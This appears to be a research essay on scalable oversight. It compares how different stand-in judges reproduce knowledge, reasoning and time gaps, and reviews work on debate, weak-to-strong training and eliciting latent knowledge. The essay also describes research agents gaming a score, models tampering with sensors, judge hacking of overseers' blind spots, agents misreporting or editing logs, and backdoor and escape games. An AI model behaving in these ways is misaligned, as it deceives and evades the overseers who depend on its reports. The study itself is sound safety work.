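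The two experiments probably gave different results because the false belief in Carro and colleagues' questions leads directly to the wrong answer, while scepticism about COVID-19 policy has little bearing on whether one type of mask filters better than another. Before the debates, human sceptics were right 62.0 per cent of the time and people with mainstream views 64.2 per cent, so a persona that faithfully copied a sceptic's beliefs would not have been much of a handicap. Carro and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that assigned beliefs may override a model's own knowledge more strongly in one experiment than in the other.

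### Playing somebody who knows less

Neither experiment asked a model to pretend not to know something, but researchers who use models to imitate customers and schoolchildren have tested this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told models to answer as people who had never heard of certain obscure products, ingredients and organisations. When asked whether the person knew an item, two models each answered no all 96 times.

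The ratings suggest that the models still used knowledge they denied having. The researchers paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Five models playing people who had heard of neither rated real items with good documented properties 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale, and real household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points lower.

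The effect is small, and some of it may come from the names, since the matching was imperfect and a real person might also guess from how a word sounds. Lee and colleagues did not test people for comparison. Still, a judge's claim to know nothing does not establish a knowledge gap. In an oversight experiment, leaked knowledge like this could lead the judge to the right answer in a close case, and researchers would wrongly credit the procedure they were testing.

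Withholding one particular fact is easier. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models playing a character in a scene would reveal something the character couldn't know. Many did, but most of the six proprietary models kept to what the character knew. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) reports that stronger models could feign ignorance of listed concepts, even when asked trick questions meant to elicit them, while other models struggled.

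Imitating a lower level of ability is much harder. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 on a reading test. They prompted each model to answer as a typical child of 10 or 11 who might not always be right. The pupils answered 69 per cent of questions correctly, and the models between 96 and 99 per cent. Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones tended to match the children less closely.

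Telling a model to act as a below-average pupil was unreliable. Balog and Bakken tried it on two models, and one largely ignored the instruction. Changing right answers to wrong ones at random gave the correct average score, but the errors didn't fall on the questions such pupils tend to miss.

Taking the text away worked better. The model read the passage, wrote down at most four facts and answered from those alone. With the best-matched model, the difference from the pupils' average fell from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. Dropping facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the most important ones, so the improvement came from having less information rather than from the role.

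The model still didn't struggle with the same questions as the children. Balog and Bakken measured how closely the patterns of difficulty matched using a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between one half of the pupils and the other was 0.90. The best-matched model reached only 0.30, and picking answers at random reached 0.41, probably because questions with more options are harder for everyone. Judged by the average score alone, the imitation would have seemed nearly perfect.

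*HACHIMI-II* (2026) addresses the problem with a separate program that tracks what a simulated pupil has learned and sets rules for how the language model may answer. The resulting spread of scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to that of real pupils than the best competing method's. But the program needs a model of the learner, and nobody has a comparable model of a person overseeing a system that surpasses every expert.

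### The gaps an instruction can reproduce

An instruction can imitate a knowledge gap when the missing knowledge is a short list of facts, though some of those facts may still affect the judge's verdict. If the facts are in a document, withholding the document is simpler. If the judge learned them in training, experimenters would do better to choose questions that the training didn't cover, and should measure the judge's accuracy before the debate. A judge that lacks the knowledge should score near chance on both true and false statements, whatever belief it has been told to hold.

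Instructions are least suited to simulating a reasoning gap. To play a judge who can't combine two clauses of a lease, a model would have to work out which inferences that judge would miss, then miss only those. This takes more skill than judging the lease. A model that just gives more wrong answers can match the judge's score without making the same mistakes, like the simulated schoolchildren. It may also respond to help differently from the judge, because it already understands the missing step and has to decide whether the judge would now understand it too.

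Simulating a time gap by instruction is more promising, provided the instruction changes what the judge does. In *Counting the Bandages*, the prompt led the model reviewer to skip checks, so it hadn't seen the figures and wasn't pretending when it missed errors. Telling a model that it has only two minutes doesn't stop it from using every clause of a lease that is already in its prompt. A limit on tokens or on how many pages it can open would be more dependable.

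Telling a model to hold a false belief simulates an overseer who starts out wrong, a different weakness from gaps in knowledge, reasoning or time. The model can reproduce the wrong answer, often more consistently than people do. But it is a poor guide to whether an argument would change that overseer's mind. Five models given the same instruction responded to debate in different ways, and none came close to the 24-point improvement among people who actually held the belief.

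## Which gaps each kind of stand-in reproduces

No stand-in has every weakness a future overseer might have, and some have weaknesses the experimenter didn't intend. In this table, "partly" means that a weakness appears only in some versions of the experiment, or in a form unlike the real one.

| Stand-in | Knowledge gap | Reasoning gap | Time gap | Human beliefs and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
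| Judge who can't see a text | Yes | No | No | Partly, if the judge is a person |
| Judge with a time limit | Partly | No | Yes | Partly, if the judge is a person |
| Restricted model | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Weaker model | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Instructed model | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Non-expert person | Yes | Yes | Only with a time limit | Yes |

Hiding a text from the judge comes closest to producing only a gap in knowledge. When Khan and colleagues gave their main model judge the story, it regained almost all its accuracy, so it had lacked little besides the facts. Human judges still have their biases, but they have no prior beliefs about a story they have never read.

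A time limit doesn't change the judge's ability, but it creates a temporary knowledge gap about any page the judge hasn't opened. People in a hurry may rely more on whatever they saw first, and a real overseer could well have the same bias.

Different restrictions on a model create different gaps. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* switches off the judge's written reasoning, which reduces its computation without changing what it knows. A short context window can remove facts as well as computation. Switching off written reasoning may also create a reasoning gap, because some models can't draw a difficult inference without writing it out.

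Weaker models make logical errors even when given every premise, and they usually have less factual knowledge too. But a smaller model isn't always worse at the task. In the DeepMind training experiment, the solver started slightly less accurate than its "weaker" judge and overtook it only after some training. Debate can also fail when the gap is wide. On the programming problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped where the debater's solve rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than the judge's, but failed where the difference was 13.2 points.

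An instructed model can withhold a short list of facts, but it can't reliably imitate a person's reasoning errors. It reproduces a time gap only if the instruction makes it look at less. It can start from a false belief, but it doesn't give it up the way people do.

Non-experts have real gaps in both knowledge and reasoning, along with human biases. This makes them the most realistic stand-ins, but it also makes the cause of a procedure's failure hardest to identify, because the experimenter can't remove one gap and leave the others.

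### The choice of gap changes the result

Debate looks strong when the judge lacks facts and mixed when the judge reasons less well than the debaters. In the early timed studies, it didn't help at all. But those experiments differed in much more than the kind of gap:

| Experiment | Main gap | Who argued | Who judged | What debate had to beat | Could judges ask questions? | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
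| Hidden stories, 2023 | Knowledge | People | People | One adviser | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | Knowledge | Models | Models and people | One adviser, or no help | In some debates | Yes |
| Timed reading, 2022 | Time | People | People | Story and quotations | No | No |
| Tasks with no hidden article, 2024 | Skill | Models | Models | One adviser, or no help | No | Yes against an adviser, rarely against no help |
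| Code and logic, 2026 | Reasoning | Models | Models | A solution defended by its author | No | In three pairings out of five |

The experiments also used different questions and scoring rules. In the 2026 experiment, the critic could agree with the solution, whereas the other experiments assigned the debaters opposing answers. For reasons like these, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* doesn't try to fully reconcile the results.

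Whether judges can ask questions probably matters less than the choice of baseline. Khan and colleagues found no improvement from letting judges ask questions, and preliminary tests for the 2026 experiment showed no significant effect, though neither involved a person under time pressure. The baseline probably matters more because Parrish and colleagues chose one that was much harder to beat.

A comparison within one experiment is better evidence that the gap itself matters. Kenton and colleagues used the same debaters and judges throughout, and debate improved on unaided judging more reliably when an article was hidden from the judge. However, the questions mostly changed along with the gap, although one science test was used both with and without a hidden explanation.

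Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to revise a belief. This would explain why experiments with hidden stories produce such good results, but it would also mean that those results are weak evidence about whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts and draws the wrong conclusion.

### How weaker models err

A weaker model and a non-expert person can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues' debates raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but the accuracy of the small model Gemma 3, with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The people knew little about the topics at first and learned something, whereas Gemma started with many correct answers and changed them.

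Models also favour answers that resemble their own. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and they suspected that the judges preferred models from their own family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this preference extends beyond families. They measured how far two models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

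similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 68 per cent of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84 per cent, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is and, when there are more than two options, whether the models choose the same wrong one.

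Nine models then judged other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model's 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

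The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The study used multiple-choice questions and open models available by early 2025, so the trend may not hold for longer arguments or current models.

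When a model judge makes some of the same mistakes as the debaters, an experiment could make a procedure look worse than it would be with human judges, who might catch errors that the models all miss.

The same concern applies to panels of judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss each debate before giving a final verdict. Panels drawn from five different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent during the discussion. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies fell from 51 to 48 per cent, which could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason they improved.

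### A weak teacher instead of a weak judge

An overseer can also train a stronger model by labelling examples, without ever debating or questioning it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and measured how much of the gap between the two it recovered:

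gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the same student trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 70 per cent, and the same student trained on correct answers scores 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 60 per cent and recover none of it.

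On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. This was the most worrying result, because that task is the closest to how developers train chatbots.

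A weak teacher has gaps in both knowledge and reasoning, but Burns and colleagues name two ways it differs from a human supervisor.

**Human mistakes may be easier to copy.** A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it is wrong. The students in the experiment did not start out with this ability to predict their teachers, and larger students copied the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did.

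The students' original training text probably included simple science questions like those in the tests, along with people's answers. A superhuman model's most important knowledge, however, may not appear in any human text, which could make it harder to draw out.

Both differences could make the results too optimistic. Burns and colleagues partly addressed the second by testing an image model that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and it still did much better than the weak classifier that taught it. They suggest using labels from third-graders to check whether the results carry over to human supervisors.

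Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from their teachers on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Part of the gain came from things the teacher knew and the student didn't. This is a reason to expect human teachers to do better than weak models, since a student model's mistakes probably differ more from a person's than from another model's. But a person's mistakes may also be easier to copy, which would hurt the student. The schoolchildren's labels would help show which effect is larger.

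Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses weak-to-strong training as a test problem for AI research agents, and describes the weak model as standing in for humans. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods to a task about people's preferences between chatbot replies, and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

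The agents' best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They think they may not have drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

Some agents got high scores without using the weak teacher. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. On code, agents ran the programs and read off the results. The researchers disqualified these entries. In general, if an experiment scores only final accuracy, a method can score well by avoiding the weak supervision that the experiment is supposed to test.

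The agents could also submit their predictions for scoring against the correct answers as often as they liked. A developer supervising a superhuman model would not have such a score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can improve a training method when someone can measure success, but weaker evidence that the method would work with a human teacher. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, addresses problems that existing tests can measure, such as deception, and does not cover tasks that are hard to supervise.

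### An experiment to separate the gaps

To find out which gaps debate can close, researchers would need to keep the questions and debaters the same and change one thing about the judge at a time. They could write new sixty-page leases, which no model could have seen in training, and ask yes-or-no questions that require combining several clauses. Two copies of a strong model would read each lease and debate each question once, and every judge would read the same transcript.

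Researchers could vary the judges in three ways:

- **Facts:** the judge gets the whole lease, or a copy in which irrelevant pages of the same length replace the decisive ones. Removing those pages without replacing them would give a hurried judge less to read.
- **Skill:** the judge is the larger or the smaller of two models from one developer. The debaters should come from another developer, to reduce any preference for familiar arguments.
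- **Time:** the judge has enough tokens to read and reason about everything, or about a tenth as many. The transcript counts towards the limit, since a real overseer would have to read it too.

Combining these gives eight conditions:

| | Decisive pages | Judge | Time | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Included | Larger | Ample | Whether debate distracts or misleads a judge who needs no help |
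| 2 | Missing | Larger | Ample | Whether debate supplies missing facts |
| 3 | Included | Smaller | Ample | Whether debate makes up for weaker reasoning |
| 4 | Included | Larger | Short | Whether debate shows a hurried judge where to look |
| 5 | Missing | Smaller | Ample | Compared with 2, whether a weaker reasoner can use the facts that debate supplies |
| 6 | Missing | Larger | Short | Compared with 2, whether a hurried judge can use those facts |
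| 7 | Included | Smaller | Short | Compared with 4, whether a weaker reasoner can use a pointer to the right page |
| 8 | Missing | Smaller | Short | How debate performs when all three gaps occur together |

In each condition, the judge would answer some questions alone, some with only the debaters' quotations and some after the full debate. In condition 2, if quotations helped as much as the full debate, debate would be helping mainly by finding evidence. In condition 3, if the full debate helped much more than quotations, the debaters' explanations would be making up for the judge's weaker reasoning.

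Judges would start from different levels of accuracy, so researchers should compare the share of each gap that debate closes. Suppose the judge in condition 1 scores 92 per cent alone. If debate raises accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent in condition 2, it closes 30 of the 42 points, or 71 per cent of the gap. If it raises accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent in condition 3, it closes 5 of the 22 points, or 23 per cent. In that case, success with hidden facts would be a poor guide to success with weaker reasoners.

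The researchers would first have to check that the gaps exist. Even with every page and ample time, the smaller model should do clearly worse than the larger one, and giving it more tokens should not help. If more tokens did help, condition 3 would also contain a time gap.

Researchers can use data from all eight conditions to estimate the effect of each gap, so the experiment can be fairly small. Roughly 600 questions would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a gap changes the benefit of debate by five points. Detecting that two gaps make each other worse by the same margin would take about four times as many. Models carry nothing over from one question to the next, so researchers could ask several questions about each lease.

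This design leaves out human beliefs and biases. Kenton and colleagues, who used no human judges, say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow and accurately judge a superhuman AI's arguments. Researchers could repeat conditions 2, 3 and 4 with lawyers as the stronger judges and laypeople as the weaker ones, and ask for their opinions before each debate. They could assign missing pages and time limits at random but not legal training, so the comparison of skill would be less certain than the other two. If debate closed about the same share of each gap for people as for models, researchers would have good reason to trust the cheaper experiments with models. If not, they would know which gaps to study with human judges.

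## Which gap matters most for overseeing superhuman AI

An experiment like the one with leases could show which gaps debate closes, but not which gap will cause the most trouble when people oversee a system that surpasses every expert, because the experimenters decide how wide to make each gap. Some researchers expect overseers to lack facts, while others expect them to lose track of the reasoning or run out of time. Still others worry about mistakes people make even when they have the facts, the ability and the time.

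### Facts that no overseer can look up

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Its developers use it to search for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may have represented the tampering in order to predict the footage, but people couldn't detect it however long they studied the footage, just as studying the rest of the lease couldn't make up for the missing page.

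Overseers could ask the model, but *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why training doesn't guarantee an honest reply. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 questions whose answers they know. A model that tells the truth gets full marks, but so does one that works out what the questioner believes and repeats it. The two models answer differently only when the questioner is wrong, as with the cameras. If the developers had got 50 of the answers wrong, the truthful model would score 9,950 and the other 10,000.

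ARC, the research group that published the camera problem, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. An overseer who was given the missing page of a lease could read it, but an overseer who was given a printout of every number inside the system still couldn't find the fact about the cameras, even though the printout would contain it.

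Better records shrink the knowledge gap but don't close it. Many facts that seem private to the AI leave traces. Developers can log everything an agent does, and a second camera may catch tampering with the first. The overseer's problem then becomes finding time to read a long record. But a capable enough system might tamper with both cameras, and a log of actions doesn't show why the system took them. The records may also omit what overseers most need to know, which is whether a well-behaved system would still behave well if nobody could catch it.

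### Arguments that no overseer can follow

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests using missing information as a proxy for human limitations, for example in tests where the judge doesn't see all of an agent's actions. The researchers who hid stories from judges warned that their results might not apply to gaps in reasoning.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that research on scalable oversight generally assumes an AI system can certify its answer to a weaker judge, either by providing a solution or by breaking its argument into steps in a debate.

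*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some of those steps will still be hard. For example, researchers checking whether a new AI agent is secretly pursuing its own aims may need to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is. The judge can read everything about the experiment and still not know how much weight to give it, and experts are likely to disagree. A mistake could undermine every safety assessment that cites the experiment.

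Such mistakes may also be correlated. Suppose five experiments each have a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If the experiments all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 1 in 5. An overseer who treats such experiments as independent will be far too confident.

Breaking up the question is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, as the same paper acknowledges. How often this holds for AI safety research is an open question. Developers could also refuse to act on any argument that people can't follow. They would then lose the benefits of plans that depend on such arguments, and a company whose competitors accepted those plans would be under pressure to accept them too.

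### More work than anyone can check

Buck Shlegeris thinks people often make mistakes about oversight because they ignore its cost. Developers will need to oversee so many actions that they can spend only a small part of a project's budget on each. He expects much of the danger to come from early systems that aren't far ahead of people. A reviewer who could spend the whole budget on a harmful action by such a system would probably catch it, but one who had only the usual small part might well miss it. On this view, a technique such as debate is valuable if it gives developers better labels for the same money.

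A company with 500 reviewers working eight hours a day would have 240,000 minutes of review time daily. If its agents took a million actions a day, the reviewers would have about 14 seconds for each. Shlegeris adds that larger models may learn from fewer examples, so developers could buy fewer, better labels. At a thousand labels a day, reviewers could spend four hours on each. This would help with training, but reviewers who have to stop harmful actions before they take effect can't check only a thousand of the million. Slow reviews would also delay the agents.

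*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects some figures on how much human checking agents need. In a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. Another study compared two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For either system to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review some of its output: 39.2 per cent for one and 29.6 per cent for the other, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks. Presumably it was harder to tell which of the first system's answers needed checking.

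Money helps only if it can buy a correct verdict. Ten experts paid for a month might still disagree about the experiment, and no budget would recover what the cameras never recorded. Shlegeris's argument is also strongest for early systems, since more capable ones may take more actions that are too subtle to judge on any realistic budget. However, a shortage of time is the easiest gap for AI to fill, because a weaker model that developers trust can read logs all day, though its verdicts may be unreliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as potentially brittle.

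### Mistakes that a system can learn to exploit

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that training depends on human judgement at every stage, yet researchers have hardly examined how people make these judgements. They list five bottlenecks:

- biased judgement that changes with context
- conflicting values
- limited attention and throughput
- difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
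- limited expertise for checking answers

The third is a time gap and the fifth is mostly a gap in knowledge and reasoning, so their account partly includes the other answers.

Bias leads people to repeat mistakes, which is much more dangerous than making random ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20 per cent and 5 per cent, a false claim survives a check 25 per cent of the time in the worst case. If the checks are independent, it survives five in a row about once in 1,000 times.

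Now suppose the person always misjudges the same 5 per cent of claims. Repeated checks don't catch these mistakes, so about 5 per cent of false claims get through. A system rewarded for convincing this person could learn to make mostly claims of that kind, and then nearly all its false claims would get through. Researchers call this judge hacking. Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters could steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

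His partial remedy is a jury, which works only if jurors make different mistakes. Suppose eleven jurors each have an independent 30 per cent chance of getting a question wrong. The majority will then be wrong about 8 per cent of the time. But if a shared bias raises each juror's chance of error to 70 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 92 per cent of the time.

Letting jurors discuss the case may not help either. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of Claude, jurors in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, discussion favoured right answers, with minority jurors giving up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time.

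Debate did, however, help many of Carro and colleagues' participants to correct a false belief. When the researchers gave more weight to the votes of more confident people, as AISI proposes, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. But the debaters defended assigned statements and had not been trained against these judges. Carro and colleagues therefore say that their results concern average cases, whereas a system trained to persuade would look for the worst ones.

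Researchers can study human error directly, without a stand-in for the overseer. This is a good reason to work on it now, but it doesn't make human error the largest problem.

### Four games against a stronger opponent

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses four games between language models to estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens. In each game, one side tries to get past an overseer. Every model plays both roles and receives a separate Elo rating for each, calculated from its wins and losses. The ratings use the same formula Kenton and colleagues used for debaters, but with a scale factor of 400 instead of 500, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

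The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line until it could play no better. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success, 400-point gap |
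|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret enemy among them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | Overseers improve, opponents don't | 9.4% |

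The last column gives calculated success rates for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. The gap is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system.

Suppose ratings for overseeing and for escaping both rise one point for each point of general ability, and the final system is exactly as good at escaping as the first overseer is at catching it. Oversight in a single step of 400 points then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three equal steps, all three succeed 56 per cent of the time, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

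Engels and colleagues estimate that success falls further when the final system is stronger. Even 51.7 per cent is far from the standards they cite for other dangerous technologies, such as the American limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. A debate judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, whereas in Wargames the AI system usually escaped, so the results don't show that debate is five times as safe as the other procedures.

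A single measure of ability also doesn't show what the overseer lacks. The overseer has a knowledge gap in Mafia, where the enemy knows its own role, and in Wargames, where a narrator tells each side only part of what has happened. In Backdoor Code, the overseer sees the whole program but doesn't know which input triggers the fault. The three success rates are similar, but extra information would probably help most in Mafia and Wargames, while a better programmer would probably help most in Backdoor Code.

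More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers, so the low figure for code doesn't show that overseers understood less of the code as attackers became more capable.

Chatbot Arena scores are also a rough guide, since they partly reflect which replies people like. No people played these games, and the researchers didn't vary the time allowed. The researchers told the models to deceive but didn't train them to, which may make oversight look easier than it would be in practice.

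### Correct results that people don't yet understand

In July 2026, an AI system helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, with a counterexample that was very hard to find but very easy to check. Under the conjecture, if a map is built from polynomials and a number called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value at every point, the map is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output.

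In the counterexample, which takes three numbers to three numbers, the determinant is always −2. Yet these three inputs all give (−1/4, 0, 0):

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Anyone can check this with school algebra. For instance, the third number in the output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which for the second input is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. In general, the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to vanish. (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently an arithmetical slip.)

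*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced the map on 20 July and credited Claude Fable with work that led to it. The paper's computer-checked verification has the same date, so the gap in ability that made the map hard to find didn't prevent people from checking it.

An explanation took longer. Tao starts from the fact that a typical cubic expression is the product of three linear factors. One factor can be separated from the other two in three ways, so three inputs can share an output. He confirms one step by calculation but still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which combinations of variables appear in the map but leave its coefficients as an open problem.

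STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to submit a video of themselves explaining their work. Its *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) warns that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

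The number of papers is also straining human review. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions because its committee feared that too many would make meaningful discussion impossible. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600, but its public list shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000. People submitted these papers, and the figures don't show how much of the work AI systems did, so this is only a rough example of agents producing more than people can review.

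### Which gap binds on which task

When a machine can check an answer completely, the overseer doesn't need to know what the system knows or follow its reasoning, but somebody still has to make sure the machine is checking the right thing. This is easy for the Jacobian conjecture, which can be stated precisely in a sentence, but nobody has an equally precise statement of "this software does nothing its owner would object to". Tests are a poor substitute, since the backdoors in Engels and colleagues' experiment had to pass all the program's original tests. For machine-checkable tasks, time is the main constraint, because people must write the specification and decide which of many correct results deserve attention.

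Knowledge is the main constraint when only the system knows the deciding fact. Suppose an agent runs a safety test twice and reports only the better result. If a log shows both runs, a reviewer only needs time to read it. If the agent could edit the log, neither more time nor a better reviewer would help. Developers can therefore turn some knowledge gaps into time gaps by deciding in advance what to record and preventing the system from altering the records. These records can show what the system did, but not what it would do in a situation that has never arisen.

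When quality is a matter of judgement, the reasoning gap and human error are both likely to be serious problems. Li and colleagues note that an autonomous agent's full output may need human judgement yet be very hard for even an expert to judge. For example, reviewers of a plan for making the next AI system safe may not see why it would fail, and a system trained on their approval could learn which kinds of plan they tend to overrate. Extra time would help only if it led the reviewers to notice the flaw.

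Time is probably the most common limit on overseers in 2026, because agents already produce a lot of work that people could check but don't have time to. For a system that surpasses every expert, tasks that depend on judgement look more dangerous, because developers can't use a proof checker to judge the work and better records won't settle whether it is good. These tasks are also the hardest to study, because they rarely have the known answers that experimenters need.
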